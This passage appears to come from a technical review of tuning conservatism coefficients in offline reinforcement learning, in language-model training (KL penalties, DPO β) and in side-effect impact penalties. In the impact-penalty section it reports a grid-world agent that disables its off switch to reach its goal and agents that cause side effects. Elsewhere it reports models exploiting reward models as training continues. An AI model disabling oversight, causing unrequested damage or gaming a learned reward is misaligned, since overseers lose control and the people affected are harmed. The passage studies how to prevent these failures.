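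This rule favors policies whose estimated value matches the log's, which is −1.36. Since the logged robot acted at random, a good policy should have a higher value. If a policy would earn 0.5 and its critic estimates this correctly, the rule gives it an error of 1.86, while a policy no better than random, with an equally accurate critic, gets an error of zero. The rule can also favor a critic that greatly underestimates a good policy.

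If the rule were used to choose α, it would tend to pick a strong penalty. In the two-treatment example, CQL's estimate falls to the logged average of 1.05 at α = 5, so the rule would choose 5 whether treatment b was better or worse. Picking the highest starting value, as Paine and colleagues did, has the opposite bias, toward a weak penalty.

Comparing estimates with logged returns can still expose failed training. One of the six algorithms, an older form of Q-learning, produced an estimate of 324, although the highest possible return here is 100. The limit that Liu and colleagues used would have ruled out this estimate without penalizing policies for improving on the log. Chu and colleagues did not test any learned policy with players, so their results don't show which policy people would prefer.

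### Policies measured after deployment

The few studies with real outcomes mostly come from online services, which can test a policy on a small share of users. In an *A/B test*, a company assigns some users to the new policy and others to the old one, then compares the results. For a 2022 study, LinkedIn deployed the policy that did best in offline evaluation directly to an A/B test. The study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, describes this as a way to avoid a separate round of online tuning.

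*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares offline estimates with A/B results for six policies. The estimates were systematically too high but generally correlated with the A/B results for the number of notifications, visits, clicks and weekly users, so they could still help choose between policies. In separate offline tests, adding CQL's penalty made results more consistent between training runs and kept the number of notifications closer to that of the existing policy.

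*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports cost and net profit per user for deployed policies based on IQL. FQE and another offline estimate broadly agreed with the A/B tests about which policy in each pair was better. However, these comparisons covered pairs that the A/B tests had already confirmed, so they weren't predictions. One policy also reused an earlier IQL policy's settings on newer data, which tests the effect of new data but not the choice of settings.

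These comparisons are between whole policies, so they don't show whether a different degree of conservatism would have done better. They also come from services with many users and short-term outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, found little work that uses offline selection methods to guide deployed programs when samples are small, as they usually are in medicine.

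*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a year of records from a municipal water treatment plant to choose settings for predicting sensor readings. It compares the settings using learned models of the plant instead of the plant itself. Because the task is only prediction, later readings can show whether a prediction was right without anyone running a new policy, but they don't test a policy for running the plant.

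Some companies keep adjusting conservatism after deployment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Horizon, a platform whose notification policy learns first from the old system's log. Horizon uses offline estimates to choose which policies to A/B test. A controller then adjusts the threshold for sending a notification to keep the overall rate close to the old system's, and the program retrains every day on the new data. Its A/B results start neutral and improve as more of the training data comes from the new policy.

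## Similar coefficients in language-model training and impact penalties

Coefficients that keep a system near a reference also appear outside offline reinforcement learning. Language-model developers use one to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, and safety researchers use one to discourage an agent from disturbing its surroundings. Studies that varied these coefficients partly test whether the difficulties of offline methods also occur elsewhere.

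### Training against a reward model

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses. They train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to maximize

(average score from the reward model) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference, usually the same model before this stage of training. The formula resembles BRAC's, with the reward model in place of the critic and β as the conservatism coefficient. The reward model learns from a fixed set of responses that people compared, so it has to extrapolate when it scores very different responses.

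Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves away from its reference. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and other reward models, called proxies, learned from those labels. During training against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was close to

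d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the setup. This curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. If a/b is 3, the best KL divergence is about 55, and if a/b is 3.3, it is about 99. A developer who overestimated the ratio by 10% would therefore allow nearly twice the best divergence. Estimating the ratio also takes gold scores, which nobody has when the true standard is human judgment.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy's score without raising the gold score. They left the penalty out of their other experiments, but warned that this result could be sensitive to other settings.

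If the result holds more widely, a developer may not need a separate run for each coefficient. They could cover much the same range by training once without a penalty, saving the model at intervals and asking people to rate each version. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues didn't test this way of choosing a coefficient.

### β in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. This makes it more like offline reinforcement learning, because the model learns only from responses already in the data. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

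−log σ(β · [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two responses, and 75% of people prefer the first. The loss is lowest when the trained model's odds of giving the first response are 3^(1/β) to 1. That is 3 to 1 at β = 1 and 9 to 1 at β = 0.5, but 59,049 to 1 at β = 0.1.

If only one person has compared the two responses, the loss at any β keeps falling as the odds grow, so how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and training length as well as β.

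*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven values of β with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary was better than a human-written one. This win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. With the loosest settings, it peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no deterioration with IPO.

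A developer could not have found the best setting from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither a model's loss nor its accuracy at ranking the pairs was clearly related to its win rate.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains one reason DPO runs are hard to compare. At the start of training, the gradient of the loss is proportional to β, so a lower β weakens the constraint but also shrinks the training steps. With a fixed learning rate, models barely moved from the reference at very low β, moved furthest at an intermediate value, and moved less again at higher values. Runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference. Kruzhilov proposes a version of the loss that lets users set the constraint strength and the step size separately.

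This may also explain a disagreement over what β means. Most papers treat a higher β as more conservative, but *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats it as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. Under Kruzhilov's account, each description could be right over part of β's range, although neither paper tests this directly.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

In later sweeps, the best values were toward the bottom or in the middle of the ranges tested. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) reports that a DPO variant did best at β = 0.01, and that 0.05 and 0.1 restricted learning too much. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. Lower values generally did better, though not at every step. The paper doesn't identify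 a safe limit on divergence.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three coefficient values, and the middle one, 0.03, gave the best final results on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Lower values made the gains less stable, and higher values limited the model's improvement.

*Learning When to Plan* (2025) used a KL penalty with coefficient β to train a language-model agent to play Crafter, a survival game. The agent did best at β = 0.1 and about as well up to 0.2. At 0.05 it wrote only one plan per game, at the start. At 0.3 it often chose invalid actions.

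For mathematics problems with checkable answers, removing the penalty can work best. *AGPO* (2026) tried coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, and 0 gave the highest single-attempt accuracy on all five tests, by at most 1.6 points. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps, so someone had to decide when to stop. The paper credits its training method for making the penalty unnecessary. Another likely reason is that answers are checked against a key, so there is no learned reward for the model to exploit.

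According to *The Viscosity of Logic*, developers in practice tune β for performance on the tasks they care about. This requires evaluating the outputs of trained models, which the sweeps did with an AI judge, a gold reward model, game scores or tests with answer keys. In offline learning, this would be called online evaluation, although it needs no contact with users.

### Setting β from the training data

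Some methods adjust the penalty during DPO training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces one and describes another, β-DPO, which adapts to how strongly the model favors the preferred response in each pair. These methods can respond to differences between pairs, but they rely on the model's own probabilities, much as the adaptive versions of CQL rely on the critic's own estimates. Training statistics are only weakly linked to win rates, which is a reason to doubt that such signals are enough to choose the best setting.

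Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead derive how far a model should move from the number of comparisons in the data. In their simplified setting, response quality follows a normal distribution, and the improvement over the reference is at most about

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term applies because a model that stays close to the reference can't select very strongly for good responses. The log(pM) term applies because the data can identify only so many good responses. K should therefore grow in line with log(pM). A lower limit gives up some of the possible improvement, and a higher one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

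They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Under the rule, ten times as much data raises the allowed divergence by only 2.3.

The rule is more useful for judging how the limit should change than for setting its level. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p = 1 but 5.7 if p = 0.001. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preferences about one prompt carry over to others, so a developer can't count it directly. CQL's threshold for α similarly depends on a constant that the user doesn't know.

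### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings in ways its task doesn't require. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times some measure of how much it has changed its surroundings, usually compared with doing nothing. This lets the designer discourage damage without listing every possible kind, but the designer still has to choose λ.

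In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They give the agent a set of random goals and estimate how well it could pursue each one after the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these estimates, divided by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals after doing nothing.

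They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. The agent received 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. The default was λ = 0.67. In the crate world, low values of λ led to side effects, and above λ = 1 the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any other goal. The penalty for this is exactly λ, which makes the total reward 1 − λ, and that is negative when λ is above 1.

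One world needed the opposite setting because the agent could disable its off switch to reach the goal. The basic version of the method left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no single λ worked for both this world and the ones where the agent was supposed to reach its goal. Improving the measure of impact solved this problem. A version that used a perfect model to plan nine steps ahead behaved well in all five worlds at λ = 0.67.

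In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and a hidden score measures how much it disturbs green ones. They raised λ gradually during training to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the return of an agent trained without the penalty and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The lowest value tested did best, so the sweep doesn't show whether a lower one would have done better.

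They tuned the settings on one task and reused them on three others. The table compares the results with those of the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells (used for tuning) | Higher | 28% |
| Removing cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Creating cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creating cells with random new growth | 111% | 39% |

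The default λ helped on every task, but much less on some than on others. Without sweeps of λ on the other three tasks, it isn't clear whether a different value would have removed this difference.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for every penalty in every grid world. They reported only the result for the weight with the best hidden score, so the paper doesn't show how sensitive the results are to the weight. It does show that some failures aren't caused by the choice of weight. In a world with a box, relative reachability did almost perfectly. A simpler penalty, which counted every irreversible move equally, scored zero even at its best weight because it treated a slightly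 displaced box like one stuck in a corner.

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), used a rule that doesn't need the hidden score. Its agent earns a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The researchers tried weights on this bonus from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the highest one that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network. With the exact bonus, which the researchers could compute in three worlds, the agent caused no side effects. With the estimated bonus, it averaged 0.12 to 1.04 side effects per episode in four worlds, compared with 1 to 3 for an ordinary agent.

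This rule favors caution and uses only rewards that a designer can observe. It suits tasks where the safe route yields as much reward as the harmful one. If avoiding damage reduced the reward by more than the rule allows, it could rule out every safe setting.

Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes effective. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the range of useful values can be very small. If only values between 0.62 and 0.66 work, for example, a designer who moves in steps of 0.1 will find that the agent does nothing at 0.7 and does harm at 0.6. Sometimes no value works, as in their example of a chemical plant where the penalty counts the mass of the waste but not its toxicity. With a high λ the plant shuts down, and with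 a lower one the agent may choose a process that produces less waste but more poison.

Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation has no principled way to choose λ. They adjust a similar weight during operation according to observed losses, so their method requires trials.

Another problem with penalties for specific violations is that raising them may have little effect on training. *TAP* (2026) multiplied the penalty by 4 or 8, yet most risky episodes still ended in a violation. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 and one earns −1 for a violation. The violation's reward is 2.65 standard deviations below average. If the violation earns −8 instead, its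 reward is still 2.65 standard deviations below average, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to that difference.

The opposite failure occurs when the agent learns only from the penalty. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with a penalty but no reward for completing the task never completed it, regardless of the random seed.

### Comparison with offline reinforcement learning

The best coefficient clearly varies between tasks for attainable utility preservation, as it does for offline methods. The evidence that it varies for language models is weaker. The best values range from 0 to 0.1, but they come from studies that used different training methods, whose coefficients aren't directly comparable. Studies that report several tests usually ran them all on the same trained models, so agreement between those tests doesn't show that the same β would work with different training data.

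In all three fields, an easily available score can favor settings with too little conservatism. A reward model's score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, much as off-policy estimates tend to be most inflated for the least conservative policies. More comparisons can reduce the reward model's error. With impact penalties, the task reward leaves out side effects, so even a perfect measurement of it would usually favor λ = 0. The SafeLife tasks where the penalty raised the reward are exceptions, perhaps because the penalty made learning easier.

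The fields differ most in how easily developers can run small trials. A language-model developer can generate responses privately and have people judge them before release. It takes about 780 judged pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of comparisons against another, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The earlier comparison of two hospital policies needed about 1,600 patients on each. However, judges can be wrong. If an AI judge is biased toward long answers, for example, it may score a setting higher when the setting mainly makes answers longer.

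The developer of a language model can also calculate the reference model's probabilities exactly, while a hospital has to estimate how its doctors behave. When a reward model scores a complete response, the score doesn't depend on estimates of later states, so errors can't build up from step to step as they do in Q-learning. These differences probably make it easier to control how far a language model moves from the reference model, but the developer still has to work out how far it should move.

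Researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, where they can look up the hidden score afterward. In a real factory they would have no such score, and they might learn that λ was too low only when the agent broke equipment. Language models that act on their own may pose the same problem. A developer can read a draft email before anyone sends it, but may not learn the effects of an agent's changes to a live database until after the agent has made them.
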